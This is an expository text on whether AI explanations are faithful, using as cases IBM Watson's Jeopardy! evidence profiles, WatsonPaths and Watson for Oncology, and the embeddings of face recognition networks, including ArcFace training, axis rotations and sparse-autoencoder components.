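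The last column shows why Argentina scored higher than Bolivia. Location contributed most to Argentina's lead, while popularity favored Bolivia. Being a country raised Watson's confidence in Argentina, but it doesn't help explain the choice because Bolivia is also a country.

No single dimension decided the result. If we remove location from both totals, Argentina still leads by 0.3. If we also remove either passage support or source reliability, Bolivia wins. But removing location alone lowers Argentina's confidence from 77% to 35%, and Watson might then not buzz. The same evidence can therefore have different importance in explaining the answer and in explaining the decision to buzz.

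A user could also get the wrong answer by changing the weights. Multiplying the weight of popularity by more than about 2.7 would put Bolivia first. In the Bethel College example, the clue gives a good reason to change the weights. A user who keeps adjusting them until they get the answer they expect would learn little about whether that answer is correct, and the new profile would no longer explain Watson's original answer.

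### What the bars leave out

If each bar is the sum of its features' contributions, as in this table, the bars add up to the log-odds. But Brown and colleagues also allow the program to average the scores or combine them in other ways, in which case the bars may not add up to the log-odds. The vertical axis of Ferrucci and colleagues' chart is labelled only as relative strength, so readers cannot use it to recalculate Watson's confidence.

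Even an exact total can hide negative scores within a group. In one of the patent application's examples, the location dimension contains three finer scores, two of them for distance. Suppose the contributions behind Argentina's +1.8 were −0.4, +0.6 and +1.6. The bar would correctly show strong support overall, but a user would have to open it to see that one score counted against Argentina.

A bar may also include contributions from missing evidence. For example, a scorer that compares dates cannot work when the clue contains no date. For each feature, the developers added a second one that recorded whether its value was missing, and the regression learned a weight for that too. Together with better rules for filling in missing values, this raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. A bar labelled "time" could therefore have a value even when Watson compared no dates, much as the spam filter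 counted the absence of a word.

### Scores that depend on the other candidates

Watson also compares each score with the scores of the other candidates for the same question. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. The regression uses both the standardized score and the original.

Suppose a feature is 1 if a candidate is a country and 0 otherwise, and there are 100 candidates. If 50 of them are countries, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the standardized score for Argentina is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. If Argentina is the only country, its standardized score is about 10.

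This is a sensible way to choose an answer. If the clue asks for a country and the search found only one, being a country is strong evidence. But the amount that being a country contributes to Argentina's score then depends on the other candidates, so it can change even if nothing about Argentina does. A display that showed only "correct type: strong support" would omit part of the reason for that support, which is that the other candidates were of the wrong type.

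This also complicates counterfactuals. If the search had found one more country, the average would have changed, and with it every candidate's standardized score. To find out what would have happened, the program has to recalculate all the scores instead of just adding one row to the table.

### Question classes and earlier phases

The same score can have different weights for different questions because Watson has separate models for puzzles, multiple-choice questions, questions about dates or numbers, and questions where the expected type of answer is unclear. A user who learned from the Chile profile that location counts heavily could not assume the same for a puzzle. The profile would need to name the class of question, and a wrong classification could contribute to a wrong answer.

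The phases make exact contributions harder to calculate. If every phase used a simple weighted sum, a program could multiply the weights together to find how much an original score affected the final one. Gondek and colleagues work through this case, but they used logistic regression in every phase because it performed well. With logistic regression, log-odds are converted into a confidence between phases, so an original score has no fixed effect on the final result.

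For example, suppose a later phase gives the earlier confidence a weight of 4. If that confidence is 50%, a passage that adds 1 to the earlier log-odds raises it to 73%, which adds 0.92 to the later log-odds. If other evidence has already brought the confidence to 95%, the same passage raises it only to 98%, which adds 0.12. The program could average the passage's contribution over different orders of adding the evidence, as the SHAP score does, but the result would be a post-hoc explanation.

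Watson can also use evidence for one candidate to score another. One clue asks for the country that has Sunan International Airport. The airport is in Pyongyang, and most texts mention the city instead of North Korea, so Pyongyang gets strong passage support although it is not a country. In the evidence diffusion phase, Watson can use Pyongyang's scores as extra features for North Korea. A user who opened the passages behind "North Korea" could therefore find some that mention only Pyongyang. The profile would need to show how the two are linked for the user to understand why those passages are there.

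Watson's developers found that all their improvements together raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a single regression. The multiple phases and the separate models for question classes accounted for 1.6 of those points. A single regression with the other improvements would have been slightly less accurate, but its contributions would have added up exactly. IBM had good reason to want the extra accuracy because it was trying to beat champions, but the simpler version might have been better for a user who has to check each answer.

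### Why a weight has its value

Despite these problems, a carefully built profile can faithfully report the scores Watson calculated, the weights it used in a given phase, and the passages its algorithms scored. Unlike a LIME explanation, the profile comes from the system's own records. It can also point the user from an answer to a text, which MYCIN could not do.

But the profile does not show why the regression gave location a particular weight. A low weight might mean that location is poor evidence, or that another feature already supplies the same information. Brown and colleagues also suggest that training would give location more weight if Watson had better geographical data. So the weight reflects both the quality of IBM's data and how much location matters to the question.

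Overlapping features make this worse. Suppose two scorers always give the same value, and the developers put one under passage support and the other under source reliability. The regression could give each a weight of 1, or give the first a weight of 2 and the second 0. Watson's answers and confidences would be identical, but the two bars would change. Ferrucci and colleagues found that each algorithm's effect on Watson's performance changed as they added others that overlapped with it.

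Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) argue in *Explaining Watson* that the published papers and patents explain how Watson works but not why it works. They knew of no theory of its multi-stage scoring, or of how many scorers such a system should have. They also knew of no other team that had built a question-answering system as accurate as a *Jeopardy!* champion. A user doesn't need a theory of the scoring to understand why Watson ranked Argentina above Bolivia, but one would help in judging whether the same method would work on other kinds of questions.

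### Whether the sources are right

The profile also can't show whether what a source says is true. The source reliability score reflects what Watson learned about its sources in training, so if a usually dependable encyclopedia printed the wrong date for Nixon's pardon, that date could still get strong support. The user can open the passage and confirm that Watson read it correctly, but has to look elsewhere to check the date.

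Accurate sources can also support a wrong answer. The reports of Chile's dispute with Bolivia may all have been accurate, but they still raised the score of the wrong country. Their popularity reflected how often people wrote about that border, which has nothing to do with its length. A user who opened those articles could notice this without knowing the answer, because the question is about length and the articles are about a dispute.

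## Watson in medicine: inference graphs and treatment advice

After *Jeopardy!*, IBM set out to sell Watson to hospitals, where doctors would have to check its answers before acting on them. Eric Brown, IBM's director of Watson technologies, expected doctors to ask which sources Watson had consulted, what logic it had applied and what inferences it had made (IBM, 2013).

IBM's two best-known attempts to meet this need provided very different kinds of explanation. WatsonPaths, a research system developed with Cleveland Clinic's medical college, displays a graph of its inferences. Watson for Oncology, a commercial product, displayed ranked cancer treatments beside published studies.

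### Splitting a case into smaller questions

A single document usually states the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue, but a medical case often requires facts from several. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of diagnosing a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and worsening kidney failure. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is 9 grams per decilitre, and her red blood cells have a normal size and colour.

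Before building the system, they asked medical experts how they would solve such cases. Many drew a graph that led from the findings to likely causes and then to a conclusion. For this patient, it goes as follows:

1. A haemoglobin level of 9 is low, and low haemoglobin indicates anaemia.
2. Her red cells are normal in size, so she has normocytic anaemia.
3. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red cells, so her kidney failure puts her at risk of a deficiency.
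4. Erythropoietin deficiency causes normocytic anaemia, so it is the most likely cause of her low haemoglobin.

Each step relies on one general fact that a reader can look up. The graph also shows which details were not used in any step, such as her age and her diabetes.

WatsonPaths builds a similar graph by sending questions to Watson. It first extracts the findings from the patient's description and selects which to pursue, usually favoring symptoms and abnormal results over normal ones. A small hand-made map of medical relations, such as "cause of" and "finding of", determines the questions for each finding, such as "What does type 1 diabetes mellitus cause?" WatsonPaths adds every answer above a set confidence to the graph and then recalculates how strongly the evidence supports each statement.

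Lally and colleagues call the result an assertion graph, which consists of statements about the patient joined by lines called edges. Each edge has a relation, such as "indicates", and a confidence, which at first is Watson's confidence in its answer. WatsonPaths can also store the passages behind that answer, so a user can follow a path back to the texts that support it.

The WatsonPaths paper illustrates the system's method with a question about which part of the nervous system is most likely affected in a 63-year-old man who has a tremor at rest, an unexpressive face and difficulty in walking. WatsonPaths combines his findings into a single question about which disease causes them, and the answers include Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. It also works backwards from the multiple-choice options. For the substantia nigra, a region of the midbrain, it generates a question about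 which disease is most likely to affect that region, and one answer is "Parkinson disease". A program that matches medical terms then links the two names, which completes a path from the man's symptoms to the substantia nigra.

Combining the findings makes the question more precise but the explanation less precise, because a single edge covers all the symptoms. To find out how much the tremor counted, a doctor would have to ask Watson the question again with the tremor left out.

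### Calculating belief over the graph

The main method of calculation treats each edge into a statement as an independent reason to believe it. Suppose that a resting tremor indicates Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and difficulty in walking indicates it with strength 0.4. The belief in Parkinson's disease is then

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.4) = 0.88.

If another edge leads on from Parkinson's disease with strength 0.9, the next statement gets 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

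MYCIN's combining formula gives the same result, since 0.8 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.88. But WatsonPaths takes its numbers from Watson's confidence in its answers instead of from medical experts, and that confidence can be a poor measure of how strongly one thing indicates another. Lally and colleagues note that fever is a finding of Lyme disease but has so many other causes that it is weak evidence for the diagnosis. An edge from fever to Lyme disease could therefore have high confidence and an accurate supporting passage, yet still mislead the reader. Lally and colleagues also tried a version that reasons from diseases to the findings they would cause, but it did not detectably improve accuracy.

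The graph also omits part of the calculation. WatsonPaths runs several other methods on the same evidence, including one that adds up feature values and one that multiplies the chances that a disease explains each finding. A logistic regression then combines all the results into the final confidence. Displaying the main method's beliefs would accurately represent that method, but it could not fully explain why one answer ranked above another.

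### Results on medical exam questions

Lally and colleagues tested WatsonPaths on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation material, none of which they had used in development. Of the 500 questions, 156 asked for a diagnosis. They compared WatsonPaths with two simpler systems. One, the baseline, searched medical texts for each sentence of the case and chose the option that appeared most often in the results. The other was Watson, which took the whole case as one question.

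| System | Correct, all questions | Correct, diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 20% | not given |
| Text search baseline | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

WatsonPaths did better than Watson when a second finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis or wasn't explained by it. It also seemed less likely to be misled by irrelevant details. These are good reasons to think that the inference steps improved its answers. But WatsonPaths still got more than half of all the questions wrong, and it had a list of options to choose from, which a doctor with a new patient may not have. The experiment measured only the answers, so it cannot show whether the graphs would have helped anyone notice the wrong ones.

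### An error in the first step

Every path in the graph starts from the findings that WatsonPaths extracts from the description, and this step was unreliable. On new cases, it had a precision of 71% and a recall of 65%, counting both the findings and the links between them, such as the link between a symptom and the word "no". If a set of cases contained 100 such items, the program would find 65 of them and add about 27 wrong ones.

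Suppose a doctor writes that a patient has a resting tremor but "no difficulty in walking", and the program misses the "no". One of the system's methods gives every extracted finding a confidence of 1, so the false finding would count as certain. With the strengths used above, the belief in Parkinson's disease would be 0.88 instead of the 0.80 that the tremor alone supports. A doctor who opened the passage behind the new edge would find an accurate statement that Parkinson's disease causes difficulty in walking, because the program's only mistake was about the patient's symptoms.

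A missed finding is even harder to notice. If the program missed the diabetic woman's kidney failure, it could still reach normocytic anaemia from her blood results, but it would lack the best clue to the cause. The graph would have one fewer starting point, and nothing in it would show the omission. The only way to catch either error is to compare the extracted findings with the original description.

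IBM's researchers knew that the system might need users' help. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report, describes how users could clarify questions and judge evidence as the system worked, and the later paper suggests that they could also help to identify findings. Real medical records are harder to read than exam questions. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over four years on a different Watson project, an adviser for cancer doctors. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that the adviser struggled to decipher doctors' notes and patient histories.

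### Ranked treatments and supporting studies

Watson for Oncology largely avoided this problem because hospital staff could type in the patient's details. IBM agreed in 2012 to have doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, train the system, and began selling it a few years later. For each patient, it showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange or yellow, and treatments to avoid in red. It also linked to studies and other material about the options. IBM said this gave doctors "the rationale and supporting evidence" for each approach.

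Ross and Swetlitz (2017), in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, investigated the product three years after sales began. They found that its recommendations came entirely from training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. The system learned which treatments these doctors preferred, rather than learning from how long patients had lived on each treatment.

At a training session on bladder cancer, Ross and Swetlitz watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers decide what to recommend for a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option. One of the oncologists said it was hard to know whether a treatment should be green without evidence, but they had to choose a colour anyway. A doctor elsewhere would see the same green for this choice as for one based on large trials.

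According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, or invented patients. By July 2017, there were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that developers had first used historical cases, but that these did not always reflect the newest standards of care. Invented cases also allowed the system to cover more treatment options. This is a reasonable argument for using invented cases, but it confirms that the ranking depended on what a few specialists would do.

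### Whether the studies caused the recommendation

Ross and Swetlitz report that when a doctor asked for advice, Watson derived a recommendation from its training and then searched published studies, some of them selected by Memorial Sloan Kettering, for support. If so, the studies attached to the recommendation had not produced it.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for IBM, are less clear about how the system used the literature. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, they call the training cases the system's "source of ground truth". They describe the literature as a collection that the system can search for evidence matching a patient, which fits the journalists' account. But they also write that the system analyses published evidence and guidelines to provide treatment options,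 which could mean that the literature affected the ranking.

Enrico Coiera, who studies health informatics, looked for an answer in the appendix to a study of the system. He found only that a list of patient features went into an unspecified learning program, which presumably matched them to treatments (Coiera 2018, *Journal Review*). None of these accounts gives a formula for the ranking. They suggest that the supporting studies were attached afterwards, but a score from the literature may also have affected the ranking. The supporting studies must have had some indirect influence, because the specialists who trained the system had read the medical literature.

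Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, normally used taxanes, a type of chemotherapy drug, only when cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The system sometimes recommended a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread there. The supporting study showed that the drug worked for patients whose cancer had spread, so it gave no reason to use the drug for these patients. The system could not show Kang the actual reason for its recommendation.

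A faithful explanation might have been that the New York specialists had preferred a taxane in training cases with certain features. Kang could have asked which features mattered and whether the specialists' reasons applied to his patient. XPLAIN could answer a question like this from the medical facts it had saved. Watson for Oncology apparently had no record of why a specialist had chosen a treatment, and a search for related studies could not recover those reasons.

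The display also gave some users a false idea of where the advice came from. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said he told patients it was like a "worldwide consultation". Another doctor there said the articles had given him more confidence in a chemotherapy that he and his colleagues had already considered. The articles may well have been good evidence for that treatment, but a doctor who thinks the system based its advice on them could count the same specialists' opinion as two independent sources of support, the literature and a machine that had weighed it.

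### Unsafe advice and the end of the product

In 2018, STAT obtained internal slides from two presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had given the previous summer. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the system recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug has a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with severe bleeding.

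Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation was part of system testing and did not concern a real patient. The documents did not mention harm to any patient. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, quotes IBM's reply that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". IBM said it had released 11 software updates in the previous year and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

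The case shows the limits of attaching literature to advice. A search for studies of bevacizumab in lung cancer could easily find genuine trials in which it helped patients. The doctor would need to see whether and how the system had taken the bleeding into account.

Lohr reports that IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by 2021. IBM later announced that it would sell parts of its Watson Health business to a private equity firm, according to InformationWeek's *Watson Health Sale Signals More Pragmatic AI for Healthcare*.

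### What agreement with doctors measures

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its advice matched that of doctors. In the best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda, Norden and colleagues compared its advice with that of a panel of specialists at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore on 638 breast cancer cases. They reported 93% agreement.

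Coiera shows how much this depended on the method of counting. The system's top recommendation matched the panel's choice in 46% of cases. Counting matches with its "for consideration" list as well raised agreement to 73%. The specialists then reconsidered only the 170 or so cases in which they had disagreed with the system, which raised agreement to 93%. They did not reconsider the other 470 or so, so the study could not detect any changes of mind that might have lowered agreement. One of Norden's own slides described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

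Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better design at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They compared the system's recommendation with the treatment the patient's doctor had chosen. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was the system's.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same treatment | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
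| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctor's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctor's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

The study reports that 70% of the system's options were the same as the doctor's choice or acceptable alternatives to it. "Acceptable" meant only that a treatment followed the hospital's own practices, and the panel never reviewed the 166 identical pairs. Of the 147 pairs it did review, it rejected the system's option in 75 and the doctor's in 47, so the doctor's choices were an imperfect standard for judging the system.

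Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanations were faithful, because these studies compared only the treatments, not the reasons for them. Two systems could recommend the same drugs and display the same articles even if one ranked treatments by their trial results and the other copied a few specialists. The articles could be a faithful explanation only for the first system. If Kang had favoured a taxane for his patient, the case would have counted as a success in such a study, although the article on the screen would have been just as irrelevant.

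Disagreement with a system's advice does not show that its explanation is unfaithful either. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* describes research in China in which disagreement was mainly due to economic constraints. A system could faithfully explain why it chose a drug even if the patient cannot afford it.

To test whether the explanation is faithful, researchers would have to change what supposedly caused the recommendation. They could remove the displayed study from the system's library and see whether the ranking changed, or change the patient's lymph node status and see whether the taxane was still marked green. The Bangalore and Bangkok comparisons included neither test.

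Agreement can also be high because doctors do as the system recommends. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and Ross and Swetlitz were told that its doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The advice may have been better than anything those patients could otherwise have got. But without a specialist like Kang, the hospital's doctors were less likely to notice when a supporting study was about a different kind of patient.

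## Face recognition networks: what the node equations say

Watson built its evidence profile from named scores, such as how well a candidate answer's location fitted the clue. A face recognition network also ends by adding up a list of numbers, but these numbers have no names.

These networks are mostly used to decide whether two photographs show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph.

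### From a photograph to a match

A typical system handles each photograph as follows:

1. A detector finds the face and marks five points on it, such as the centres of the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. An alignment program turns, scales and crops the photograph so that those points fall in standard positions. The result is 112 pixels wide and 112 high. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 37,632 numbers.
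3. The network passes these numbers through many layers. In a convolutional layer, each node computes one number from a small area of the layer before. Some newer networks use transformer layers, which can combine distant parts of the image.
4. The last layer turns the results into an embedding, typically a list of 512 numbers.

The system then compares the two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity. If it first scales both to length 1, this is

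*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂.

The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured typical distances for five networks. For one with 50 layers, their figures correspond to an average similarity of about 0.71 between photographs of the same person and almost exactly 0 between photographs of different people. The first average is somewhat too high because their formula includes each photograph's comparison with itself.

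Someone outside the network chooses the threshold. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) set it for four networks so that 1% of pairs of different people would wrongly match. The networks then missed between 0.20% and 0.33% of the true matches. A border agency would probably want far fewer false matches and would have to accept missing more true ones.

### Training with the ArcFace loss

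*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used way to train these networks. One of the paper's training sets has 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. During training, the network has an extra layer that stores a list of 512 numbers for each person, which acts as a centre for that person's embeddings.

For a photograph of person *y*, let θ*y* be the angle between the embedding and her centre, and θ*j* the angle to the centre of another person *j*. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, is

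*L* = −log [ e^(*s* cos(θ*y* + *m*)) / ( e^(*s* cos(θ*y* + *m*)) + the sum over all *j* ≠ *y* of e^(*s* cos θ*j*) ) ].

Deng and colleagues set the scale *s* to 64 and the margin *m* to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the training task harder, which pulls photographs of one person closer together than correct classification requires. Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph's embedding is 50 degrees from the right centre and 70 degrees from the wrong one. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero, and the network would learn almost nothing from the photograph. With the margin, the formula treats the 50 degrees as 79, and the loss is about 9.3. The loss stays substantial until the embedding is within about 41 degrees of the right centre.

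The training program calculates how each weight in the network affects the loss, then changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. Deng and colleagues repeated this 180,000 times on the large training set, using 512 photographs each time.

The finished system omits the layer of centres used in training, because it has to compare people who were not in the training set. Those centres were the only part of the network that corresponded to anything with a name. The loss did not require any of the 512 coordinates to represent the shape of a nose or the distance between the eyes.

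### One node

Take a node with inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, weights 1.5, −0.5 and 2.0, and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −0.1. It computes

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2.0 − 0.1 = 0.30 − 0.45 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.55.

The node then applies a rectifier, which replaces a negative result with 0 and leaves a positive one alone. The output is 0.55.

This is as easy to explain as the spam filter's classification of a message. The third input added most to the sum, the second reduced it, and the output would have been 0 if the third input had been 0.125 or less. If the third input had been 0.1, for example, the sum would have been −0.05, and a small change to any input would still have left the output at 0.

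But the spam filter's inputs were words, whereas the 0.4 here is probably the output of another node, whose inputs came from other nodes, and so on down to the pixels. Knowing that the third input contributed 0.80 doesn't explain the node's output unless we also know what that input represents.

### Twelve billion multiplications

Deng and colleagues' 100-layer network takes up 250 megabytes. If each weight takes four bytes, that is about 62 million weights.

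The number of operations depends on the sizes of the layers. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) lists these sizes for a standard network of this kind. Each layer in the first group outputs a 56 × 56 grid with 64 numbers at every position, or 200,704 numbers. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, each number takes 9 × 64 = 576 multiplications, so the layer takes about 116 million. In each later group, the grid is half as wide and half as high but has twice as many numbers at each position, which leaves the number of multiplications per layer unchanged. A hundred such layers take nearly 12 billion multiplications for one photograph, slightly more than the number of operations in Gilpin and colleagues' ResNet example.

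As with ResNet, a printout of all the node equations would be a complete and faithful explanation. But neither a traveller turned away by the gate nor the officer deciding whether to let her through could use it as a reason.

Size is not the only problem. Even the last step is hard to explain, although comparing two finished embeddings takes only 512 multiplications and a sum. That sum has the same form as the log-odds in Naive Bayes, with one exact contribution per coordinate. If the similarity were 0.7, the average contribution would be about 0.0014. An officer could read all 512 rows in an hour or so, and the length of the list is a less serious problem than the rows themselves.

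### The same match on different axes

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, and that the two photographs gave (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Now turn both by 45 degrees:

| | First photograph | Second photograph | First term | Second term | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| After turning | (0.99, 0.14) | (0.99, −0.14) | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.96 |

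On the original axes, both coordinates support the match equally. After the rotation, all of the support comes from the first coordinate, and the second counts slightly against the match. The similarity stays the same because the rotation does not change the angle between the embeddings.

A developer can build such a rotation into a network by changing the weights of its last layer. The new network would give the same similarity as the old one for every pair of photographs, just as the two loan trees that tested income and debt in different orders gave the same decision for every applicant. Each network's list of contributions is faithful to that network, but it is hard to see why the traveller should care which network the airport installed.

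The ArcFace loss depends only on angles, so it would not change if all the embeddings and centres were rotated together. The loss therefore favours no particular set of axes, though training may still favour some slightly, because the last step of Deng and colleagues' network rescales each coordinate separately. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, take the stronger view that for the network "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other".

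The same trick is possible in principle with any sum of products. Nobody would use it on a spam filter, because readers know the words "free" and "winner" but wouldn't recognize a mixture of the two. A face network's coordinates have no such familiar meanings, so mixing them doesn't make them harder to interpret.

### Terms with a place on the face

Before its last layer, a standard network has a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. It would be easier to attach each number to a part of the face if each position described the part of the photograph beneath it.

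Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested which pixels affect the numbers at a given position on the grid. They altered a photograph a little at a time to bring the numbers at one position towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In a fairly shallow network, the changed pixels mostly lay in a fixed local area. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, positions in the top row of the grid drew on the middle of the face. So in the deeper networks, a position on the grid doesn't reliably show where its information came from.

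Ozturk and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network so that it processes 33 overlapping 28-by-28-pixel patches of the face separately and averages their embeddings. The similarity of two faces is then an exact sum over pairs of patches, divided by the lengths of the two averages. Each term compares two whole embeddings, so rotating the axes does not change it.

They report that this network is nearly as accurate as standard ones, and that a version with 56-by-56-pixel patches is more accurate. This is good evidence for Rudin's claim that interpretable designs need not be much less accurate, in the field where that claim seemed hardest to defend.

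The sum has 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms, but only 33 of them compare the same place on both faces. The others compare different places, such as one person's eyebrow and the other's chin. In an alternative design, Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks for different positions and used logistic regression to weight the similarities, which leaves one term per position. This design did better than a whole-face network on frontal photographs but worse when the pose varied.

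The other complication is that each term identifies only a location. An officer could learn that the area around the eyes accounted for much of the match, but not what about the eyes mattered, because that information is spread over 512 unnamed coordinates.

### What single nodes encode

Researchers have also tried to name the coordinates of ordinary networks. Parde and colleagues studied the 512 nodes that produce the embedding in a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They tested the network on about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people.

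First they deleted nodes at random and measured how well the rest could identify people. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Nodes kept | 512 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | about 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Parde and colleagues found that it did not matter much which nodes they kept. The nodes' outputs were almost uncorrelated, so the nodes were not all carrying the same information. They conclude that every node provides its own strong information about identity, which is why a few nodes can identify faces well.

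They then measured how much of the variation in each node's output went with identity, sex and viewpoint (how far the head was turned):

| | Accuracy using all 512 nodes | Nodes with a significant effect | Average share of a node's variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | AUC about 1.0 | 100% | 69.1% |
| Sex | 91.1% correct | 71.5% | 0.45% |
| Viewpoint | within 7.35 degrees | 54.7% | 0.20% |

The 69.1% share for identity is inflated by the large number of people in the study. Grouping 22,000 photographs by 3,531 people would account for about 16% of the variation even if a node's output were random. The share for identity also includes the share for sex, because the study gives each person one label for sex. Even so, identity clearly dominates, and no node could be called the "sex node" or the "viewpoint node". Sex accounted for at most 4.1% of any node's variation.

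Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, report that a subset of nodes in a face network is selective for identity and matters for recognition. This may be compatible with the findings of Parde and colleagues, despite the apparent disagreement. Parde and colleagues predicted that anyone who looked for nodes with high outputs for some people and low outputs for others would find many, and warned that this would miss how much information the low outputs carry.

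### What directions encode

Directions, which combine all 512 nodes in fixed proportions, separate different kinds of information more clearly than single nodes do. Parde and colleagues identified these directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. Information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so directions, sex mainly in those from about 150 to 200, and viewpoint mainly in those after 200. They compared the original nodes with these directions and found that every node mixed all three kinds of information.

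So better axes exist, at least for broad properties. But finding them takes an analysis of thousands of photographs after training, and they are coarse. A traveller who is told "one of the first 150 directions" still does not know what about her face failed to match.

The embeddings also encode lighting. Parde and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group with carefully controlled pictures of faces. The embeddings formed male and female regions, with a cluster for each person inside them. Within each person's cluster, the pictures separated by lighting (ambient or spotlight), and within each kind of lighting by viewpoint. The network retained all this information although its task was only to tell people apart.

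Leroy and colleagues looked for the influence of 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, smiling and sex, in five networks, using photographs of 1,965 celebrities. For each attribute, they took one photograph per person and compared the distances between photographs of people who shared the attribute with the distances between photographs of people who did not. The distances differed for most attributes. The strongest effects tended to come from attributes that vary little among one person's photographs, which makes sense because those are the most useful for identifying someone.

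These findings about the whole model show that sex affects where embeddings lie, but they don't show how much it contributed when the gate compared this traveller with her passport.

### Looking for named concepts

A more ambitious method tries to break a single embedding into parts that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that turns the 512 numbers into thousands of new ones, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the embedding by adding up fixed directions, one for each number that is not zero:

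rebuilt embedding = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … (plus a constant in some versions).

Here, a component is a direction *d* with its number *z*. Ideally, each component will correspond to one recognizable thing, such as a beard. Researchers developed the method for language models, and Rot and Grm (2024) applied it to faces in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

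In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) followed this with a larger study of two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Their autoencoders had 65,536 components, too many to inspect, so they sampled 200 from each, choosing ones that were active for hundreds or thousands of photographs. For each component, two examiners looked at up to 256 photographs that activated it most strongly, and they named it only if they agreed on a name.

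The paper presents 16 named components, including infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses and red cheeks. In a survey, 89 people described in their own words what the photographs for 11 of these components had in common. For infants, 98% gave an answer similar to the examiners', but only 19% did for red cheeks and 17% for a large forehead. Rot and colleagues also inspected components that were active for more than a tenth of all photographs, and could find no pattern in the overwhelming majority of them.

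A component's name may be incomplete even when everyone agrees on it. Of the 256 photographs that most activated the component for a bindi (a mark worn on the forehead), 92 were of the same person, so that component may partly encode her face.

To check the components' names, Rot and colleagues edited photographs. When they removed the beards from pictures of older men, the value of the component for older men with beards fell from 1.67 to 0. This is better evidence than the survey because it shows that the component responds to the beard itself, not to something that accompanies it.

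They also compared the embeddings before and after each edit:

| Edit | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Remove eyeglasses | 0.88 |
| Add hair to bald men | 0.75 |
| Remove beard | 0.73 |
| Remove baseball cap | 0.68 |
| Remove bindi | 0.58 |

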